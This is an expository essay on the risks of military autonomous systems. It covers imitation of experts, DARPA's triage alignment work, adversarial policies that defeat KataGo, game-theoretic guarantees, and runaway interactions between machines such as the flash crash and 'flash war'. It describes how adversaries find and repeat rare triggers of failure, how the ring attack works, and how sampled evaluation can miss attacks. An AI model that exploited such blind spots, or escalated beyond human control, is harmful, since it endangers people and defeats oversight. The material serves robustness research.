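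However, the records usually fit more than one objective. An objective that scores every outcome as zero makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with any record. Engineers can rule that one out, but much ambiguity remains. Suppose the officers fired on every enemy launch they met, all of which were under way, and spared every fishing vessel. "Destroy enemy craft" and "stop threats to merchant ships" explain these decisions equally well, but they imply different decisions about a launch with a dead engine.

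The software also needs a model of how people make mistakes. Such models commonly assume that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(*βV*), where *V* is the value they place on the action and *β* measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose the captain with the bad memory of an exploding boat fired warning shots at 88 of 100 waving crews and approached the other 12. The ratio is about 7.3, whose logarithm is about 2, so *β* times the difference in value is about 2 in favour of warning shots. The software would infer that she prefers warning shots, although she regrets them. A record of her choices alone cannot distinguish a preference from a consistent mistake, so learning her values would also require information about the direction in which she errs.

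### Models that pass the same test

A related problem in almost all machine learning is that models with the same test score can rely on different features. For example, engineers might train two copies of the boat's recognition software on the same recordings, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. In every recording, the enemy launches carry a gun on the bow and move fast, leaving a wake. Each copy might correctly identify 99 per cent of 10,000 test images, but one could rely on the gun and the other on the wake.

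The test images can't distinguish the two copies, because guns and wakes always appear together in them. At the tow the launch has a gun but no wake, so one copy reports an enemy launch and the other doesn't. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test don't determine which of several equally successful models the engineers will get, and those models can behave differently in new conditions.

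Engineers can run several copies of the model and have the boat hold fire whenever they disagree. This precaution is easy and sensible, but it fails if all the copies have learned the same shortcut. Engineers can also collect images of launches lying still, but only after someone has realised that such images are needed.

### Copying a person's priorities

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has tried to copy something more compact than a full record of decisions. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (DARPA, 2022) announced In the Moment, a programme for difficult decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Its main test case has been battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. The programme aims to earn trust, which *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult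 decisions to the system.

Researchers describe each medic by a few attributes that shape triage choices. An early dataset used six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) used the dataset to test whether small open language models could match a high or low setting of each attribute. In the case that tests risk aversion, six casualties reach a field hospital at once, and the medic can leave some of them to an inexperienced soldier.

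*ALIGN* (2025) shows how changing a model's moral desert setting can change whom it treats first. In its example, a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt. The unadjusted model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. With moral desert set high, the model treats the other person first, on the ground that he has more "moral merit".

By 2026 the programme was reporting results on four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define roughly as follows:

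- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far someone goes looking for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how the contractor's system chooses a patient. A language model uses a few worked examples to rate how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A distance function then picks the option closest to the target person's profile.

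Suppose a soldier from the medic's own unit has caused an accident that injured him and a soldier from another unit. Medic A has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.3, and medic B has 0.2 and 0.8. With invented ratings and ordinary straight-line distance, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Merit rating | Affiliation rating | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
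| Treat the soldier from the other unit first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Treat the soldier who caused the accident first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

A system set to medic A's profile treats the soldier from the other unit first, and one set to medic B's treats the soldier who caused the accident. Unlike behaviour cloning, this approach has the advantage that a commander can read the short profile and change it without retraining the model. But somebody has to supply the options and choose the attributes beforehand. The distance function cannot choose an action that nobody listed, however well it would fit the medic's priorities.

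### Whether medics trust a machine that resembles them

The first trials were discouraging. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. It covered two attributes, the priority a person gives to saving the most lives and the priority they give to the survivors' quality of life. The researchers represented each participant's choices as a probability distribution and measured how closely a machine's distribution matched it. Participants then saw decisions without being told who or what had made them. How closely a machine matched a participant did not significantly predict how much the participant trusted it.

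The researchers then shortened the scenarios and added a score summarising how badly each patient was hurt. In the next study, a closer match did predict trust and willingness to delegate, but only for saving the most lives. When they reanalysed the same data with a new way of scoring the attributes, a closer match also predicted both for quality of life. Cohn and colleagues developed that scoring because the old one had worked poorly for quality of life, so this result needs confirming on fresh data. The clearer scenarios may also have made the task easier than real triage, where medics are not given a severity score.

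The evaluation by McVay and colleagues is more encouraging. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. The US military's health research symposium (MHSRS) lists the presentation in its 2026 session on robotics and human-machine teaming, which the draft *2026 Military Health System Research Symposium Agenda* (2026) schedules for 5 August.

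Participants first answered questions that measured their attributes. They then saw decisions from an AI matched to a profile like their own, one matched to a very different profile, and a baseline with no target profile. They rated their trust in each and chose between them. They picked the AI with a profile like their own over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices between the two. But alignment correlated only weakly with trust, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. Judging by the squares of those figures, alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

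The two results are compatible. A forced choice registers even a slight preference, whereas a trust rating also depends on the case, the person's general attitude to machines and how they use the scale. The 85 per cent figure is good evidence that medics notice when a system shares their priorities and prefer it for that reason, but not that they trust it a great deal. DARPA's 2022 plan included a human triage professional as a control, but the reported comparison is between AI systems, so it does not show that medics would choose the matched system over a colleague.

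A decision is also not better just because it resembles the medic's own. A medic who favours her own unit may prefer a machine that does the same. If the thief in the ALIGN case were a wounded enemy soldier, treating him second because he deserved care less would conflict with the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. Medics' preferences matter because nobody will use a system they distrust, but those preferences alone are a poor test of the system's judgement.

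The evaluation reveals little about unforeseen situations. Researchers write the questions about one attribute to bring out the same trade-off, so the questions resemble one another. In one set, for instance, Cohn and colleagues showed two casualties and five possible courses of action in every question. A system that matches a medic on such questions has usefully learned how she makes a known trade-off, but it might still miss something unforeseen, such as a casualty holding a grenade.

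A virtual-reality test was more realistic. Participants moved through a scene and treated casualties more freely, and McVay and colleagues found that answers to the earlier questions predicted choices such as the order in which participants treated and evacuated people. This supports the idea that people carry their priorities into less structured settings. But the answers predicted human behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the AI could have handled the same scene.

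Phase two of the programme began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to move from small units to mass casualties, but Kitware describes an extension to cyber defence, where a system would weigh confidentiality, integrity and availability against one another. The goal is delegation with the human "off the loop". The target for how often people prefer the matched system to the baseline rose from 60 to 85 per cent, and the triage result meets the higher target. Cyber defence is a harder test because the attacker adapts. In August 2026, McVay and colleagues still listed it as a possible future direction.

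British researchers have tried the methods too. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 account from Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, describes trials in October 2025 in which medics judged a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The account gives no results, but a separate group of participants will be a useful check on the American findings.

### Experts and language models in a crisis

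A wargame is more open-ended than triage questions, which isolate one trade-off at a time. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues used a wargame to compare human experts with language models. The experts played in teams through a two-move crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. Language models then simulated the teams in the same game.

The simulated and human players agreed on about half of the 21 actions and differed systematically on the rest. The differences depended on both the model and the prompt. The simulated teams' aggressiveness and the number of actions they took changed according to whether the model acted out a discussion between players or only stated the team's decision. The acted discussions contained little real exchange between the players, and telling the model about a player's background and preferences did not reproduce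 the effect those traits had on the human players.

A figure of half is hard to interpret without knowing how much two groups of experts would differ, and officers in Shattuck's study matched their own commander's intent only about a third of the time. The effect of prompting is more worrying, because a competent officer would not become more aggressive just because someone asked the question in another format. These findings concern models from 2024 or earlier, so anyone planning to use a current model should repeat the comparison. In the Moment avoids part of the problem by giving the model a numerical profile to match instead of a description of a person to act out.

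### Whose judgement to copy

Both kinds of study raise the question of which expert to use as the standard. Averaging the experts' decisions can go badly wrong. If half the officers would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average course hits it. A machine that chooses afresh at each step which half to follow does little better. At the tow, it might approach to help, as half the officers would, and then fire warning shots at the people it had approached, which the other half would have done only from a distance.

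DARPA's In the Moment program originally took its approach from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ's edge lies, so researchers compare an algorithm's outlines with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the algorithm's outlines fall within that range over many trials, they judge it comparable to a human. DARPA proposed to treat decisions the same way, by mapping an algorithm's responses onto the distribution of responses from trusted people.

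This is a sensible way to avoid inventing a right answer where none exists. It works less well when the whole group shares a mistake, and it can't be applied to an unforeseen situation, because people haven't answered that question and there is no range of answers to compare with. The programme's later work instead matches the machine to one chosen person. That makes its behaviour consistent and makes clear whose priorities it follows, but someone with authority must still decide whether those priorities are right for the mission. A commander could decide that from a profile if it covered what mattered. Officers looking at the tow would disagree mainly about how far to believe the people waving, which none of the four triage attributes measures.

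## Opponents who look for the situations nobody specified

So far the tow in the strait has been an accident. The patrol boat holds fire because a shot might kill the fishermen, and that seems a sensible default. But an enemy navy that notices this default can tow every launch through the strait behind a fishing vessel, so a situation that would arise by chance once in several years could occur every night. The law of war forbids using civilians as a shield, but the patrol boat's designers cannot count on an enemy to obey it.

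### Rare failures that an enemy can repeat

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 makes the boat fail. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* uses the same figure for hypothetical autonomous weapons that work perfectly 99.99 per cent of the time and fail badly in the rest. If encounters are random and independent, the probability of at least one failure in 100 encounters is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent, a risk many commanders would accept.

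An opponent who has found the trigger and can stage it at will can cause a failure in all 100 encounters. In a less extreme case, the opponent stages a tenth of the encounters and the trigger works nine times in ten. If the system fails in the other encounters at the rate the designers measured, 1 in 10,000, the overall failure rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 9 per cent. That is 900 times the measured rate. Making accidental failures ten times rarer would still leave it at about 9 per cent.

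The trigger is much easier to find for an enemy that has a copy of the boat's software and a simulator. That enemy could try encounters at random and find it in 10,000 attempts on average, or less than three hours at one attempt per second. At sea, where every attempt risks a launch and its crew, the same search is hopeless unless the enemy starts with a good guess. The argument is therefore much stronger for a system that an enemy can capture, buy or imitate. Designers can also run the search first, which is the purpose of testing against adaptive opponents.

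If two boats fail independently, the chance that both fail in their next encounter is one in 100 million, but if the whole fleet runs the same software, a trigger that works on one boat works on all of them. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that large numbers of weapons of the same type could fail simultaneously for this reason.

Rare failures can occur without an enemy causing them if there are enough opportunities. In Scharre's example, the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But with 60 Patriot batteries deployed and coalition aircraft flying 41,000 sorties, there were millions of occasions on which a battery could have made such a mistake. In one of the two cases, the system mistook a Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radar, and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft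 also failed. An opponent who could reproduce those conditions would need far fewer occasions to cause the same failure.

### A Go program that weak players can beat

The clearest evidence that such a search works against a very capable system comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. An attacker has no sensors to fool and can only place a stone or pass.

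Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, training it only on its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its move in any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

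The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, a Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

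Looking further ahead helped KataGo only partly. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The ring attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games when it used ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

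The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. KataGo's average strength was therefore a poor guide to its worst performance. Gleave told Scientific American that he had wrestled with whether programs like KataGo still deserve to be called superhuman.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way. The attacker itself won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. A person who understands the trick can apparently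 adapt it better than the program that first used it. An enemy without a copy of the patrol boat's software might likewise practise on a similar product and have its sailors adapt what works.

### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the new version, playing without search, was winning 94.1 per cent of games against the original attacker, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the new version searching with 4,096 visits per move.

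Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had gone on for longer. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training the defender against it. The third was a Go program they built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. They trained new attackers against each defender.

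| Defender | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from a fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
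| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder. The fresh attacker almost always lost once the nine-round defender had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the research, reports that sixteen times more search cut the 65 per cent in the table's first row to 27 per cent. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. But the attackers kept finding new versions of the ring, often with a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defender. People hardly notice the differences between these versions and find them all about equally easy to counter.

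More recent work on other games is mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that became harder to exploit as it kept playing against itself. In a small three-player version, opponents trained to beat it won only about 0.25 units a round against its later versions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent for an online strategy game came first in all ten weekly standings on a public ladder with 14,616 players. That is impressive, but KataGo was in public use for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited the ring. A ladder mostly tests an agent against people who want to play well, so it may not reveal a weakness to opponents who play badly, as the Go attackers did.

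### Deceiving military machines

Armed forces were deceiving automatic equipment long before machine learning. Aircraft drop flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles and release strips of metal foil to confuse radar. Scharre distinguishes "spoofing", which feeds a system false data, from "behavioral hacking", which exploits something the system predictably does. A decoy with a radar echo like a launch's would spoof the patrol boat. Towing real launches past it would be behavioral hacking, and better sensors would not help, because the cameras already show the scene correctly.

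Scharre's example of behavioural hacking comes from finance, where trading programs react to orders in predictable ways. Someone who anticipates those reactions can place orders that move prices, without breaking into a computer. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a US regulator said his conduct had helped cause the share-price crash of May 2010.

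In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Kott (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory ranks an intelligent adversary above every other concern about battlefield machines. He expects enemies to jam the machines' communications, show them misleading information and infect them with malware. He argues that because tactics change continually, the machines will have to learn from very few examples, some of which the enemy may have staged. For example, a boat that had seen ten harmless tows might learn to treat tows as safe, and the enemy could then use an eleventh to carry the raiding party.

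Kott and Scharre both describe what they expected, and neither reports a case in which an enemy tricked an autonomous weapon into choosing the wrong target. Armed forces have reason to keep such cases secret, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that none have happened. Go is only indirect evidence about war, and it could overstate or understate the danger. Its attackers could practise without risk against an exact copy of the program, which a navy may be able to deny its enemy. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy place to defend a system. The program is far better than any person and the attacker has few legal moves, whereas an enemy in the strait can vary its ships' paint and flags, the weather they sail in and the vessels they sail alongside.

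### Strategies that guarantee a minimum

The best objection to this comes from game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, each side has a minimax strategy, which guarantees it a minimum average result whatever the opponent does. The opponent therefore gains nothing by searching for weaknesses in that strategy.

Suppose the strait has two channels. Each night the boat guards one and an enemy launch uses one. The table gives the probability that the boat intercepts the launch.

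| | Launch goes north | Launch goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Boat guards north | 0.9 | 0 |
| Boat guards south | 0 | 0.6 |

A boat that always guards the north channel intercepts nothing once the enemy notices and goes south. If the boat instead chooses at random each night, guarding the north with probability 0.4 and the south with probability 0.6, it intercepts a launch in the north with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and a launch in the south with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Knowing these odds does not help the enemy, as long as it does not know which channel the boat has picked that night.

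*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) explains that, in return for this guarantee, a player who sticks to such a strategy gives up the extra gains available against a weak opponent. If the enemy went north every night, a boat that always guarded the north would intercept 90 per cent of launches instead of 36. A navy might willingly accept that loss. For a well-defined problem such as choosing patrol routes, randomising in this way is a good answer to an enemy who studies habits.

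Large games are harder. Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short by its exploitability, which is how much the best possible counter-strategy gains against it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure because tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle programs. But *NashPG* (2025) could compute exploitability exactly only for two small poker games. For larger games, the researchers trained an opponent to exploit the strategy and measured how well it did, though a better opponent might find weaknesses that this one missed.

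Attackers exploited KataGo, for example, using only legal moves in Go, a two-player zero-sum game with completely known rules. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on an unexploitable strategy in such games, but KataGo's actual training, on a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions, did not.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) proves a related limit on methods that save time by simulating only some pairings of attack and defence. These methods compare strategies by how they behave in a sample of situations:

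1. Take an attack that is weak everywhere, and run the method. Its budget is too small to simulate every pairing, so it leaves some out.
2. In one of the places it left out, substitute an attack that behaves identically in the sampled situations and very effectively elsewhere.
3. Run the method again. Nothing it observes has changed, so it makes the same choices and misses the dangerous attack.

The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often real attacks go undetected. But an enemy who knows the test situations has a strong reason to look for such an attack.

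Even a perfect solution applies only to the game as specified, and the table has no column for a launch under tow. If the boat lets tows pass, the probability of intercepting such a launch is zero in both rows, and the guarantee of 36 per cent no longer applies.

An enemy can also take options away, as jamming does. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the moves available to agents trained by self-play, mostly in simplified poker. When the adversary chose which moves to remove, the effect was 2.2 times that of random removal in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

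The theorem also assumes two players with opposed interests. The fishermen are a third party, and the two navies may share an interest in not killing them, so a boat that is unbeatable in the two-player game may still do great harm to people the game leaves out.

### People fall for tricks too

A human crew could also fall for the tow. An officer who approaches people waving for help may be sailing into an ambush, as the captain who once saw a boat explode beside her ship knows. Kott writes that both humans and machines can be deceived. The two aircraft over Iraq were lost even though human operators took part in both Patriot engagements. Scharre notes that a soldier can dismiss a radio order to attack friendly forces as an obvious ruse, but more plausible lies have fooled many soldiers.

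People and KataGo differ more clearly once the trick is known. Tseng and colleagues say the ring attack is consistent enough that people can easily tell novices how to defend against it. KataGo's developers had been training it against rings for well over a year when a new version of the attack beat the May 2024 network in most games.

A match in July 2026 shows how quickly a person can adjust. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones. He lost the first after struggling with an unfamiliar move, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Two days later he changed his opening, settled about a quarter of the board early with a well-known sequence of moves, and won. He also won the third game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin is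 not a typical person, though, and he had studied KataGo for months. His head start gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, and he said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms.

Software sometimes recovers from an attack faster than people do. One added rule ended the early-passing attack, and engineers can send such a rule to every copy at once, whereas a warning reaches human crews slowly and tired people forget it. The ring attack took longer to address because the program had to learn to recognise something that nobody could write down as a simple rule. A tow would probably be harder to defend against than early passing but easier than the ring, because engineers could soon teach the boat to detect a rope, but it would still have to distinguish a rescue from a raid.

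People also differ from one another, so a trick that works on one captain may fail on the next. A navy could imitate this variety by running different software on different boats. The Go results suggest that this would help against an enemy who repeats the same attack. The original ring attacker won about 97 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, but only 2.5 per cent against the vision transformer with 512. Different software would help less against an enemy who adapts, since further training raised the attacker's win rate against the transformer to 78 per cent, even when the transformer used far more search.

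Suppose an enemy stages one successful tow each night. Two launches get through if human crews learn to deal with it in two days, but about 150 do if fixing the fleet's software takes five months, roughly the time between KataGo's first ring training and the May 2023 version. No commander would wait that long. She would have to call every boat back to harbour, because they all share the flaw.

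## Several autonomous systems responding to one another

A second machine following its own reasonable rules can put an autonomous system in a situation its designers never considered, even if nobody intends it. This could happen in the strait if both navies patrolled it with uncrewed boats and each boat adjusted its behaviour to the other's.

### Two booksellers

In 2011, biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices for more than a week and explained the cause in a blog post, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first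 seller's.

Both rules make commercial sense. The first seller presumably had the book and wanted to slightly undercut everyone else. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy and would have to buy the first seller's to fill an order, so it needed to charge well above that seller's price. Some buyers might pay extra for its reliability, since it had far more good reviews.

Together the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. At that rate a price doubles roughly every three days, and a book that starts at $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, apparently because somebody had noticed, the first seller cut its price to $106.23, which brought the second seller's price down to $134.97.

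The prices could rise without limit because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. With a mark-up of only 0.1 per cent, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have drifted towards zero. Neither rule took account of what the book was worth, so nothing kept the prices near a sensible level. A reviewer who saw only one seller's program would have found nothing wrong, because the fault depended on a number in the other seller's program.

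### The same condition at sea

Suppose two hostile patrol boats each base their response on the other's last action, measured on a single scale of force that runs from closing in to warning shots to aimed fire. The first boat responds with 1.3 times the force it met, because its navy wants to deter. The second responds with 0.9 times, because its navy wants to calm things down. The exchange still escalates, because each round of action and response multiplies the force by 1.17. If a round takes ten seconds, the force grows a hundredfold in five minutes.

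In general, if the boats' factors are *r* and *s*, each round multiplies the level of force by *rs*. The exchange dies out if *rs* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The second navy could stop the escalation alone by setting its factor below 1/1.3, or about 0.77. But it would need to know the first navy's factor, which is secret, and a boat that always responds weakly may invite attack.

Caution on both sides may not be enough to prevent escalation. If two boats each respond at 0.9 times the level of action they detect, the product of the two ratios is 0.81 and the exchange dies down. But if each boat's sensors overestimate the other's actions by 15 per cent, the product becomes 0.81 × 1.15², or about 1.07, and the exchange escalates.

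Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, applied similar reasoning to arms races. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of arms that two countries hold. In Richardson's model they change at the rates

- d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *ky* and *lx* represent each country's reaction to the other's arms, *ax* and *by* the cost and weariness that restrain each country, and *g* and *h* lasting grievances. The arms race settles down if *kl* is less than *ab*. This is the booksellers' condition again, because the product of *k*/*a* and *l*/*b* must be below 1.

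If *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are all 1 and both countries react with the same strength *k*, the race settles with each country holding 1/(1 − *k*) units of arms. That is 2 units when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, there is no settled level. Near this threshold, a small change in how strongly each side reacts can therefore have a large effect, and a trial conducted well below the threshold would give little warning of it.

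Richardson's equations are too simple to forecast a real arms race, but they show where the restraint has to come from. The term *ax* represents the restraint on governments, which find arms expensive and whose voters tire of paying for them. An uncrewed boat has no equivalent unless its designers put one into its objective. Its limited ammunition prevents its response from growing forever, but that limit may take effect only after the boat has fired everything it has.

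### When the machines learn

The booksellers' programs kept the same factors throughout. If each boat instead learns from the other's behaviour, the two may still not settle into a stable pattern. Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one if players may randomise their moves, but learning does not always lead to one.

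Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that learning can be chaotic even in rock-paper-scissors. Their players gradually shift towards moves that have been doing well. When a tie gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss, the players' strategies can keep changing without ever settling, and a tiny difference at the start can lead to very different play later. The model assumes that the players never forget, adjust smoothly and learn from average results instead of individual rounds. The unpredictability has limits, since each player still uses every move about a third of the time over a long period, but that average would be of little help to a commander who needs to know what the boats will do on a particular night.

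In 2013, Tobias Galla and Farmer studied how common such behaviour is in complicated games by simulating players learning randomly generated two-player games, with many possible moves for each player. Play settled at one equilibrium in some games, while others had a great many possible equilibria. When the players had opposed interests and long memories, play was chaotic in a large share of the games. Both conditions are plausible for rival navies. But Galla and Farmer used random payoffs and one family of learning rules, whereas real encounters at sea are quite structured, so their results cannot give the probability of chaos in the strait.

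Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in some games, no rule of a certain kind leads players to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The result applies to rules that determine the players' next strategies entirely from their current ones, without sudden jumps. The games in the proof are special, but the researchers also proved a similar result about approximate equilibria for a broader set of games. The theorem does not cover methods that search at random or remember more than the current strategies.

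These results give engineers less reason to expect that two learning systems tested separately will settle into a predictable pattern when they meet. The results do not predict damage, because two boats that never settle may chase each other harmlessly around the strait, and a stable equilibrium may consist of both boats firing.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of programs pushing one another somewhere nobody intended comes from the US stock market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US markets, had their staffs investigate it, and the result was the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In outline:

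1. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.
2. One firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion. The program aimed to account for 9 per cent of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time the sale took.
3. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
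4. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.
5. Traders who profit from price differences between markets carried the fall into shares.

The sale finished within 20 minutes, although one of that size would normally have taken several hours. Scharre notes that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes.

The booksellers' condition helps to explain the fourth step. If every contract the selling program sold changed hands *m* times within a minute, and there were no other trading, the program would sell 0.09*m* times as many contracts in the next minute. Its sales would accelerate once *m* exceeded about 11. The real market was more complicated, but this simplification shows why the seemingly modest rule of selling no more than about a tenth of total trading volume gives no protection when other programs are passing the same contracts back and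 forth.

Another automatic rule stopped the fall in the futures. The exchange's software detected the rapid drop and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which ran the exchange, the pause allowed people to enter, change or cancel orders, and prices then recovered. CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also judged that the pause worked well. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke. The pause applied only to that contract, and many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes, some for a penny.

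There is still dispute over how much of the crash the programs caused. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Later researchers challenged parts of the official account, and the charges against the London trader suggest that deliberate manipulation may have contributed. Scharre concludes from these analyses that automated trading at least made the crash worse. This shows that interaction between programs can amplify a shock, but not that it can cause a crash in a calm market.

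### From flash crash to flash war

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre calls the military equivalent of a stock-market flash crash a "flash war", a conflict that machines start or enlarge before people can intervene. He argues, roughly, that speed is an advantage in battle, so rivals will let machines respond to each other without waiting for people. Each side hides its software from the other, so nobody can test how the two sides' systems behave together. If the systems begin to escalate, nobody can suspend the fighting the way a stock exchange suspends trading, and each side has to stop its own machines.

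In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), Peter Eckersley, then at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reached a similar conclusion without focusing on any particular weapon. He considered accidental conflict between interacting systems the greatest risk of military AI. He also pointed out that people can usually recover from a cascade of failures in finance or communications. US exchanges cancelled obviously mistaken trades after the flash crash, for example, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

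Scharre supports the argument with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. Perrow held that serious accidents, though they may be rare, are inevitable over enough years in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets separate faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one fault leads to the next before people can work out what is happening.

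Perrow's main example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve in the emergency cooling system was closed when it should have been open, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. The automatic safeguards and the operators all responded within 13 seconds, but did not correct the position of either valve. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

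Scharre finds the same pattern in the second of the two Patriot accidents over Iraq. After the first, the army kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing, and this precaution was one of the steps that led to the second. On 2 April a battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, which may have come from the way nearby radars were set up. The operator switched the battery to "ready" so that it could respond if necessary, but it was also in automatic mode, so it fired. Its missile hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot.

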